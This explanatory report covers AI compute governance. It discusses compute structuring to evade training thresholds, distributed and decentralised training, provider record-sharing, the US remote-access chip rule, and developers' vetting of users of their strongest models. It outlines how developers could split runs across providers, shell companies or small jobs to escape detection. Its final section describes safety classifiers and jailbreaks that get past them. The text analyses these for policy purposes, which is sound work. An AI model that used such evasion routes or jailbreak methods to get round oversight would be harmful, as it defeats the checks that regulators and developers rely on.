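In compute structuring, a developer divides or alters a training job so that it stays below a threshold or escapes notice. The term comes from banking, where some customers divide large payments to avoid a report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe three forms: training a model in stages under different accounts, training parts of it at the same time in different places, and making the training look like other work.

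Whether spreading computing over several providers or sites counts as structuring depends on the developer's purpose. Many developers do it for ordinary reasons, and a provider cannot tell the purpose from the arrangement alone.

### Several providers, linked sites and volunteers

A customer may use more than one provider, as Anthropic does, or get chips wherever they are available at a good price. CNCF's *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026), from a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, describes a test system that joined Nvidia chips in Quebec to AMD chips in Atlanta, with control servers in Frankfurt. A customer like this might train one model across all its locations or do unrelated work in each, and no single provider sees the customer's total compute use.

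A developer may also link several data centres to train one model, often because it cannot get enough electricity in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this distributed training and give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Training this way need not be much slower. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96% of the speed it had reached in one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concluded that a developer could link 23 sites with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable for a run drawing 10 gigawatts. One company controls such a run and knows how much compute the run has used. The US remote-access rule counts linked data centres as one.

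Finally, many volunteers may pool machines that they own or rent. There may be no customer to check or account to close. Kryś and colleagues call such training decentralised if nobody coordinates it centrally, but writers often use the term inconsistently. Epoch AI's article uses "decentralized" for data centres linked by a single developer. A rule aimed at large companies would cover those data centres but could miss the volunteers.

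### What a divided run leaves behind

Dividing a training run among providers or sites takes at least as much computing, and usually more, because parts that rarely communicate learn less from each step. The developer still has to get chips, move data between the parts, save copies of the model and pay for everything.

| What the run needs | What it leaves behind | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rental records | Each provider, for its own part |
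| Updates between parts running at the same time | Repeated traffic with outside addresses | The provider at each end |
| Saved copies of the model | A large upload after one stage and a large download before the next | The provider at each end |
| Money | Payments from the same company or owners | Each provider, and the banks |

The saved copies are large enough to notice easily. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, takes up about 810 gigabytes, and the copy needed to resume training is several times larger. But customers move large files for many reasons, so an upload from one provider is only weak evidence that training is split across providers. The evidence is stronger for someone who can also see that another provider's customer downloaded a file of the same size a few hours later.

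### Adding up the parts

Seferis and Fist propose a way to combine such records. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs. These providers would have to know who their customers are and record each job's chips, running time and network traffic, which they largely do already. They would also have to report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Seferis and Fist describe this reporting as only partly in place. They also assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, since a model that took much longer would be outdated.

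The method begins with a crude form of workload classification, based on three cut-offs for a job's total compute, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between its servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as possible training. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a total-compute cut-off of 10²⁴ FLOP, so that even a hundredth of a reportable run would meet it.

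The provider or central body then adds up the compute used by a customer's possible training jobs, combining jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. It inspects the customer if the total passes the legal threshold, or if the customer is computing fast enough to train a leading model within three or four years.

The speed test can catch many split training runs even if providers share no records. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three years, a customer needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or some 3,100 H100s at 34% utilisation. To finish in 90 days, it needs 38,000. If it divided these equally among nine providers, each would still supply about 4,200, more than the 3,100 above, and could report the customer without knowing about the other providers. Slower runs are harder to catch. An 18-month run needs only about 6,300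 H100s, and several providers may have to combine their records to show that the chips are part of the same run.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguises do little against such simple tests, because a customer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the computing that training requires. A popular chatbot running on 3,100 H100s would also trigger the tests. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect so few customers at this scale that inspectors could investigate each one.

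They analysed these scenarios on paper and did not test the method on real or simulated jobs. They concluded that it fails in one case, when the parts of a model can train almost independently. A developer might train the specialised sections of a mixture-of-experts model separately and join them at the end, though researchers have tried this only at a much smaller scale.

Another weakness, which they discuss less, is that the procedure starts from a list of one customer's jobs. If a developer rents through several shell companies and the providers do not discover the common owner, the developer's jobs end up on separate lists and nobody adds them together.

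A training run split into very small jobs is hard to detect for any scheme that checks jobs one at a time. Ansari describes a 2025 RAND study that models monitoring as a game between a compute provider and someone trying to evade detection. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and by RAND's model its developers could in theory have hidden this as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP. About four H100s can do a job of that size in 90 days, so a threshold low enough to catch each job would also cover a huge number of ordinary customers. Ansari adds that, according to RAND, know-your-customer checks depend on information about who users are and what they intend, not on compute thresholds. Splitting a run therefore does not defeat these checks if the provider can trace all 58 jobs to the same customer.

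### Training over the internet

Seferis and Fist's test for simultaneous jobs works only if the parts of a training run exchange a noticeable amount of data. In ordinary training, they exchange a very large amount after every step. Low-communication methods, such as DiLoCo from 2023, avoid most of this exchange. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then exchange the net changes to their weights, average them and continue from the result.

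In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used such a method to train a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join or leave during the run, although the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which provide far more computing power than a home computer. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only the largest changes, heavily rounded, which reduced each update from about 290 gigabytes to 2. Together, these measures cut traffic by a factor of about 4,400 compared with sending full updates after every step.

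Seferis and Fist considered methods that cut traffic by a factor of 500, and argued that even a reduction of 1,000 or more would leave enough traffic to detect. Covenant-72B makes this less certain. A participant who stayed for 110,000 steps would have uploaded about 7 terabytes. A provider might well notice that much traffic from a cluster that was supposed to be working in isolation, but it would be unremarkable from a cluster that serves the public.

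*Agora* (2026, unrelated to the AGORA database of AI laws) describes a 40-day run in which 330 machines, using mostly consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B at 63% of the efficiency of an ordinary H100 cluster. Each participant held only one section of the model, so nobody had the full weights, whereas a company that trains a model on rented chips normally leaves with a complete copy. As long as the sections stay apart, anyone who wants to use the model needs the group's cooperation. This resembles structured access, except that the group sets the terms instead of a developer.

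The table compares these runs with two earlier ones, using the rule of thumb for training compute.

| Run | Who could take part | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² |
| Psyche Consilience (first run) | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
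| Pluralis-8B | Anyone | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |

Quality has improved along with size. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly more than the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. Llama did better on some other tests, and the two models learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so a model that matches it three years later is still far behind the leading models.

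The runs are also small by regulatory standards. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the compute at the European threshold. A company could openly do the same amount of training in three months on about 180 rented H100s.

Kryś and colleagues worry more about whether anyone could stop such a run than about its size. In a network with no central organiser, the remaining machines can reorganise and carry on when some drop out. No project had fully achieved this when they wrote in 2025, and Covenant-72B did not either. Its participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company, and a validator decided whose work to include in each round, so authorities trying to stop the run could have started with Cloudflare or the validator.

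### How much trouble for compute thresholds?

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates how far a determined developer could take these methods in about two years. The developer would buy its chips and spread them over many small sites, each with an internet connection of 100 megabits per second. Each site would have at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the level above which one proposed international agreement would require registration.

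| Threshold | Cost of hardware | Sites | Compute needed for an equally good model in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the proposed agreement) | $1.6 million | 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 34 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's law) | $3.8 billion | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that a developer could get past every existing or proposed threshold. The last column shows what it would get for its money. Small sites do not have enough memory for a very large model, so the developer would have to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. At the Californian threshold, it would spend $3.8 billion on a model that a single cluster could match with about a fifth of the compute.

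These figures come from a simulator that Rahman fitted to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, each with no more than 16 billion parameters. The run in the last row would need thousands of sites and 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Rahman considers the general finding robust but says the exact values at the largest scales are very uncertain. The simulator assumes that the developer can find tens of trillions of tokens of text without repeating any.

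Kryś and colleagues are less pessimistic about controls on compute. They agree that structuring has become much more feasible, and think customer checks and monitoring are not improving fast enough to keep up. But low-communication methods let developers spread their chips across more locations without changing how many they need. The largest companies can adopt the same methods and keep their lead, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful.

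The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz called the fears overstated in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only about a dozen companies own enough compute to train leading models, even across several sites, and a government can track their chip purchases. The article adds that reinforcement learning needs less communication than pre-training, so this argument may weaken as developers rely on it more. By contrast, Ansari cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is ordinary distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure.

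Rahman's numbers support Heim and Pilz at the top of the range, since few organisations could spend $3.8 billion on chips and staff more than 4,700 sites without anyone noticing. Many companies could afford $31 million and 34 sites, but they would have little reason to train a model of that quality in secret when anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took about 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train. Secret training at this smaller scale would make more sense for a specialised model that nobody has published, or if a treaty had stopped such releases.

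Rahman proposes making evasion harder by registering clusters based on their memory as well as their computing power. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them can hold a large model while staying below a limit on compute alone. The proposed memory threshold is 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory used in AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. By the simulator's estimate, this would raise the cost of an illicit run of 10²⁵ FLOP by about half and require around five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Each extra site needs premises and workers, any of whom might report the project. Rahman therefore also recommends rewards for whistleblowers, a chip registry and inspections at short notice. Rahman does not recommend monitoring internet traffic, because a site would need less than 40 megabits per second, which an ordinary household connection can provide.

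Cloud companies play no part in most of this, because Rahman's developer rents nothing from them.

### Which records providers would share

A developer that rents its chips leaves records with each provider, and somebody has to combine them. For every large job, the register would need three kinds of information:

- the customer and its beneficial owners, to link accounts under different names
- the number of chips, the dates and the compute used, to add up the stages of a run
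- the volume, timing and outside addresses of network traffic, to find parts that train together

It would not need the customer's code, data or weights. At Seferis and Fist's cut-off of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would cover anyone who used about 380 H100s for 90 days.

Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' legal names with identifiers to protect their privacy. For this to work, every provider has to give the same customer the same identifier. An identifier based on the account holder's name would fail, because a customer could get a new one by setting up a shell company. The providers would need to base it on the ultimate owner, and would again face the difficulties of finding out who that is.

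The providers could exchange the records directly. Seferis and Fist think they might do so voluntarily before any regulator exists, but competition law is most likely to interfere with this arrangement. Cloud companies compete for the same large customers, and competitors can break section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States or Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty by exchanging commercially sensitive information if this restricts competition. From a list of who rents how many chips, and until when, Amazon would learn which of Microsoft's customers to approach and how much spare capacity Microsoft is about to have.

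A government office or an independent body could collect the records instead and contact a provider only when a customer's total looked suspicious. Transformer's article suggests a government programme of this kind. The providers would not see each other's records, which removes much of the competition problem. However, a government programme would need a legal basis, and the Cloud Security Act would provide one only for reports of suspected misuse, whereas this register would include every large customer. There is a narrower precedent in banking, where Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American banks from liability when they share information with one another about suspected money laundering.

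Seferis and Fist see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common procedure. Without one, a developer could rent half its compute in a country that does not take part. A national register would still be of some use, because half of a 10²⁶ FLOP run is 50 times the suggested reporting threshold. The customer would appear in the register, and an investigator could ask what the job was for and where the rest was running.

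## Refusing, limiting and stopping service

A provider with doubts about a customer has several options short of closing the account. It can ask the customer to declare what the chips are for, cap how many the customer may use, or hold a large order until the customer shows an approval such as an export licence. The large clouds already cap new accounts, which often start with little or no allowance for AI chips. Once the work is running, the provider can suspend the servers or close the account. It can also report the customer to the authorities at any stage, within the legal limits on disclosing customers' records.

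| Measure | Effect on an honest customer | What a dishonest customer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Some paperwork | Lie |
| Cap on capacity | Slower work | Rent the rest elsewhere |
| Hold until approval | A late start | Start with another provider |
| Suspension | Lost time, or a public service that goes down | Resume later from a saved copy of the model |
| Closure | A move to another provider | Use any weights it has downloaded |
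| Report | Perhaps an investigation | Leave before investigators act |

A customer's declaration is useful because a provider that later finds it false has grounds to end the contract.

The harm from a suspension depends on the job. A training run can restart from its last saved copy, so the customer mostly loses time and money. At an assumed cost of $2 per H100 per hour, pausing 38,000 of them for a week wastes about $13 million. Suspending a public chatbot immediately takes it offline, along with anything its users have built on it. A provider that suspends service when a classifier flags a job may not know which kind of job it is interrupting.

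### Accounts and jobs

Cloud companies routinely close accounts over unpaid bills, fraud and spam. Stopping one model or one job is much harder. A developer that offers a model through an API can refuse a single request and answer the next one. A compute provider can switch off servers, but if a customer is training a dangerous model and a harmless one on the same cluster, the provider normally can't tell which servers are training which model. The provider has to either stop both or ask the customer to stop the dangerous one, then check for itself whether power use and network traffic fall as expected.

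One exception is a managed training service, where the provider's own software starts each job and can cancel it. Some customers also divide their work among several subscriptions, which the provider can disable separately.

The large cloud providers' standard terms give them broad discretion to act against customers but include few rules about AI training. As of 2025, Amazon could suspend a customer immediately on notice if it decided that the customer's use posed a security risk or might expose Amazon to liability. Google's terms prohibited use that breached export-control laws. None of the three largest providers set a general limit on the size of the model a customer could train on rented chips. Microsoft prohibited customers from using its hosted generative AI services to train competing products, but this did not apply to customers who only rented its chips.

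Google and Microsoft also prohibited cryptocurrency mining without written approval. This is a useful precedent because providers can often recognise mining from how the hardware behaves. A provider could write a similar clause for training runs above a certain size.

A provider can restrict service without reading a customer's files, as Microsoft did with Israel's defence ministry in 2025. In August the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company examined its own business records and found evidence supporting parts of the report, including figures on the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands. In September it disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions but left the ministry's other services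 running.

A provider would face similar difficulties with a suspicious training run, although this case did not involve training a model. Microsoft's billing data supported the allegation only after journalists had explained what to look for. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, weeks before Microsoft acted.

A chip supplier can refuse a customer too. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The refusal could stop Megaspeed from buying more chips directly, but it did not disable the chips Megaspeed already had. The US government's remote-access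 rule also works mainly through the supply of chips, though it goes further than a supplier can.

### Who needs a licence under the remote-access rule

The rule added section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exporting sensitive technology, and took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an "interim final" rule, so companies must comply while the government is still collecting comments. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that this procedure lets the Commerce Department skip much of the usual process and that agencies often reserve it for emergencies.

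Under section 744.24, anyone exporting advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. The same applies to a "reexport" from one foreign country to another and to an "in-country transfer", which is a change of user or use within one foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider each application on its merits.

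The rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore even if the subsidiary has its own name, staff and bank account. It appears not to cover a start-up with Chinese founders and investors that moves its headquarters to Singapore and has no parent company elsewhere. The bureau expects data centres to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in restricted countries, but a shareholding alone does not trigger the licence requirement.

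The rule also covers "indirect" access. If a local reseller rents the chips and passes them on to a Chinese company, as Yunda did for Shenzhen University, the data centre has to count that compute.

Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which investigators can infer from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. An exporter therefore cannot protect itself by not asking who a data centre's customers are. According to Morrison Foerster, whether an exporter has complied depends on what it knew at the time of the transaction. If an American supplier checks carefully, ships to a data centre with only local customers and learns a year later that a Chinese company has become a customer, the supplier has not broken this part of the rule.

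The responsibility then passes to the data centre's owner or operator. When either starts providing compute above the limit to restricted companies, the regulations treat the change of use as a new transfer. Whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original export.

US export controls still apply to certain goods after they leave the country, so they can cover a chip in a foreign building. They also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. A foreign product is normally exempt if it contains only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the controls by building restricted American chips into a foreign-made server.

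The separate licence requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips. It applies even if a data centre has no Chinese customers, and the commerce secretary can add more countries. Companies with US headquarters are exempt only if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Commerce also says it may respond with import restrictions or tighter export controls if governments tolerate evasion.

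### How a rule about chips affects rentals

Under the rule, a data centre needs a licence to sign up a Chinese customer only when doing so takes its total for restricted companies over the limit of 12 million TPP. A customer using 100 H100s adds about 1.6 million TPP.

Crossing the limit without permission could hurt a data centre's whole business. Read literally, the rule covers new chips used in any data centre that provides significant compute to restricted companies, even if those companies won't use the new chips. An operator above the limit might therefore need a licence for every advanced chip it buys, including those for a local bank. A data centre that depends on Nvidia for its next generation of hardware has a strong reason to turn a Chinese customer away or keep the customer's orders small.

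Suppose a data centre in Singapore rents 700 H100s to the subsidiary of a Chinese company, which now asks for 100 more. The operator first has to establish that the subsidiary's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. It can then add up the compute:

700 × 15,832 ≈ 11.08 million TPP

800 × 15,832 ≈ 12.67 million TPP

The present contract is below the limit, and the larger one would be above it. The operator could provide 57 more chips, for a total of 757 chips and about 11.98 million TPP, but a 58th would put it just over the limit. This assumes that the data centre has no other restricted customers and isn't linked to a site that has any. If it also rented 60 H100s to a second Chinese company, the total might already be too high, depending on how the bureau decides to count separate customers.

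What the operator has to do also depends on where it would get the extra chips.

| Where the chips come from | Does anyone need a licence? |
|---|---|
| 100 new chips shipped to Singapore | Yes, because of the destination and because of the customer |
| 100 chips already in the building, until now used by a local bank | Yes, for the change of use |
| 57 chips already in the building | No |
| 100 chips in an unlinked data centre in Japan | No, if that data centre also stays below the limit |
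| 100 chips in a data centre in the United States | No |

If the operator were an American company, it would not need a licence for the destination in the first row, but it would still need one for the customer. The operator could also avoid the requirement if the subsidiary used all the chips for a commercial recommendation system, because the rule exempts that use.

A cautious operator would let the subsidiary have up to 57 chips from its existing stock, hold the rest of the order and apply for a licence. There is no reason to suspend access to the 700 chips already in use. If the subsidiary doesn't want to wait, it can rent the other 43 from someone else. The rule counts compute by data centre, or by linked group of data centres, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. To train one model across them, the company would have to connect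 the sites itself. They might then count as linked, because Morrison Foerster's description of linked data centres includes digital links.

### Contracts that were already running

Some existing rentals are far above the limit of 12 million TPP. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the limit. INF Tech's cluster was about seven times the limit, and Tencent's deal was 45 times the limit.

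Data centres that were already providing this much compute to restricted companies when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. This is the closest the rule comes to licensing a rental directly, since the chips are already in place and their use has not changed. But data centres that continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions" on chips rather than an order to disconnect the customer.

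Ninety days is short compared with the contracts. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. An operator that can't get a licence in time must either break a contract or risk its supply of chips. Tan also cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, that the bureau already struggles to enforce its hardware controls. The bureau may therefore be unable to process many applications by February.

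The rule has also started an argument about whether these rentals were lawful before November, and the industry has a strong case that they were. In January 2009 the bureau issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the regulations therefore did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a licence. CNAS, a Washington think tank, read the law the same way in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), as did Tan six months before the rule.

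The new rule nevertheless includes several statements about the legal status of earlier deployments, and Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". An earlier deployment could have broken the rules even if the rental was lawful, for example if the data centre obtained its chips with a false declaration about where they were going. ABC News reported that Singapore's government has investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations of this kind. In May 2025 the bureau also warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud company could already require a licence if the supplier knew the chips would be used to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Outside such cases, it is hard to see how an ordinary rental broke the rules. The bureau calls section 744.24 a "new control", and there would have been little need for one if the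 old regulations had already covered these rentals.

### Arguments over the rule

The main argument for the rule is consistency. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already needed a licence to buy advanced American chips, but it could rent the same chips in the same country without one. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, told a Senate committee in December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He added that remote access was a "feature" of the previous policy rather than a loophole (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*).

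John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, takes the opposite view of that policy. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had used for years. The bureau is concerned that Chinese developers could use rented chips to train and run models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

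For training, consistency is a good argument for controlling rentals as strictly as exports, because a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips the developer owns. But some military systems, such as autonomous weapons, need chips on board, as Tan notes, so rented chips can't be used in them. Egan and Heim's case for treating rentals more leniently than exports is also still somewhat persuasive, though less so for a data centre in Malaysia owned by a Malaysian company, because the US government can't see the customer's work there or order the owner to stop it.

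Tan describes a second reason for controls, which is bargaining power. The United States can offer export licences in trade talks, but an offer of slightly better chips is worth less to China if Chinese companies can rent the best ones abroad. But a government can cut off remote access to great effect only once, because Chinese companies will then find substitutes and the threat will lose most of its force.

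Several objections concern the burden on data centres, which have to identify their users and trace who owns them. Some data centres may decide that Chinese chips are less trouble. Nvidia has long argued that foreign developers who use American chips become dependent on American technology. Tan acknowledges that Chinese suppliers currently have few AI chips to export, so a data centre in Malaysia probably couldn't replace its Nvidia chips soon. It might be able to in a few years, and a customer that switches to Chinese chips may not switch back.

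China may also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year. Tan reports that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, so it could do considerable damage by restricting exports again.

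Tan also questions whether individual rentals are large enough to matter, judging INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough for fine-tuning but orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. This seems to underestimate what the chips can do. At 40% of their peak speed, 2,300 B200s perform about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They could repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training in about 54 days and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a year and a half. A cluster of this size could produce a model that very few companies have matched, though not the world's largest.

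The limit of 12 million TPP is more open to the objection that it covers too many ordinary businesses. A higher limit would exempt more of them but let AI developers rent larger clusters. The bureau can revise the limit after the comment period closes in January but doesn't have to.

### Data centres in the United States

The rule's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers data centres in the United States. Its summary refers to "overseas" data centres, but a later passage refers to data centres "wherever located", which on its own could include those in the United States.

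The licence requirement almost certainly does not cover chips sold to cloud companies within the United States, because it applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. When Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company in Virginia, the chips do not leave the country, so there is no export. The sale is not an in-country transfer either, because the regulations define that as a transfer within a foreign country. "Wherever located" therefore seems to mean any foreign country, not only the five high-risk ones. BIS also said in its announcement that the rule was meant to prevent evasion through data centres in "third countries", and Rogelberg reports that the rule does not restrict foreign access to data centres in the United States.

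A Chinese company can therefore rent as many chips in Virginia as a provider will supply, unless another restriction applies to it. The research group Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States. Rogelberg reports that ByteDance accounts for most of this share. The group expects ByteDance to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American clouds by the end of 2026, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 10,000 to 200,000. Even 10,000 B200s would be 30 times the level at which a foreign data centre needs a licence.

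Some of this compute may not go to Chinese AI laboratories. Rogelberg notes that some of the rentals may serve other purposes, and ByteDance owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business.

Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. They have probably preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on US soil. American law lets it obtain information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad, although the companies generally say they do not monitor their customers' work. If the rule moves Chinese developers to American data centres, the government may learn more about them and will be able to cut them off more easily, but it will also be letting them train on the chips it is trying to keep from them.

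Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, argued in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a data centre's location should not decide whether safeguards apply. CBS News reported the letter on 8 December in *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms*. He wrote to Bessent rather than the commerce secretary. The bureau that issued the rule is part of the Commerce Department, but the bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

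The government could not easily close the gap by deleting the word "overseas". Tan explains that the bureau has few tools to regulate domestic data centres because a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. The government could try to use emergency powers, as Trump did for Executive Order 13984, but that order concerned cyberattacks and would need changing, and a new law would be a more secure basis.

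### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most American export controls, so that the Commerce Department could control remote access as well as physical shipments. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that foreign users would need a licence to reach controlled items through a cloud network.

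Under section 744.24, the government controls chips, and it uses data centres' need for more chips to influence whom they serve. With the new powers, it could require a licence for renting out compute, even if the data centre never bought another chip. It could also apply this requirement to American data centres and impose civil or criminal penalties on providers that ignored it.

In the Singapore example, the government could then require a licence for the subsidiary's first 700 chips and stop it from renting the other 100 in the United States, but it would not have to do either. Tan expects that the bureau will have to write regulations before anything changes for providers, and those regulations would need their own thresholds and exemptions. Without such limits, a foreign company that used an American cloud only for video streaming or office software might need a licence too.

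Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced the bill in April 2025. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, which referred it to its banking committee. ABC News reported no further progress when the remote-access rule came out in November. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

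## Controls on compute and controls on models together

The Remote Access Security Act would give the US government more power over who rents AI chips, but not over who uses a finished model. Developers mostly decide that themselves. In 2026 they began checking some users about as closely as a cloud company might check a large customer. That June, the government ordered one developer to cut off all foreign users of its two newest models.

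Compute providers and model developers can set similar conditions on access, but they know different things about their customers and act at different times.

| | Compute access control | Model access control |
|---|---|---|
| What it withholds | Rented chips | Use of a trained model |
| Who decides | The provider, or a government through licences | The developer, sometimes on government orders |
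| What the decider can see | Customer's identity, number of chips, hours, power use and network traffic | User's account, every request and every answer |
| When it acts | Before or during training | At release, and again at each request |
| Whether it is reversible | Yes for the chips, but not for weights the customer has downloaded | Yes, until the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them |
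| What defeats it | Other providers, domestic chips, small jobs | Tricks that get past the safeguards, false identities, published or stolen weights |

A developer can read the requests users send to its model. It can answer a student's question about how a virus spreads and refuse the same student's next question, about how to make it spread faster. A compute provider can't make distinctions like that, so it relies on the size of the job and who owns the customer company.

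The cloud provider can act before a dangerous model exists, though, and has far fewer customers to examine. Perhaps a few dozen organisations rent enough chips to train a leading model, while a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

### Vetting users of the strongest models

Developers introduced most of the new checks because of their models' hacking ability. Security teams must find software flaws to fix them, but criminals can exploit the same flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models therefore block most cybersecurity work. Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with less blocking. All three include Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic does not offer to the public.

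OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a similar programme with two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them. Blue removes the filters that OpenAI runs around the model, but compliance rose only to 2.0% because the model itself also refuses many of these requests. Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training, which complied with 95.0%.

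Admitting the wrong person to Red could therefore do much more damage than admitting them to Blue, at least for this kind of work. OpenAI considers what applicants want the model for and whether they could improve security more widely. It also checks identities, monitors use, limits what approved users may do and requires them to sign legal attestations. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a device that stops a thief from logging in with a stolen password alone.

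Much of this resembles the customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed for compute, but OpenAI can also compare an applicant's stated purpose with the requests the applicant later makes.

A developer can also delay a model's release. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, after it reached a critical level of hacking ability in safety tests. OpenAI now offers GPT-6.2 Astra to the public. A delay keeps a model from outside users while the developer works on safeguards, but someone could still steal the weights or misuse the model inside the company.

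### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one important safeguard, smaller AI systems called classifiers that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so a user whose jailbreak (a technique for getting past such safeguards) exploited a small gap would probably reach only harmless material.

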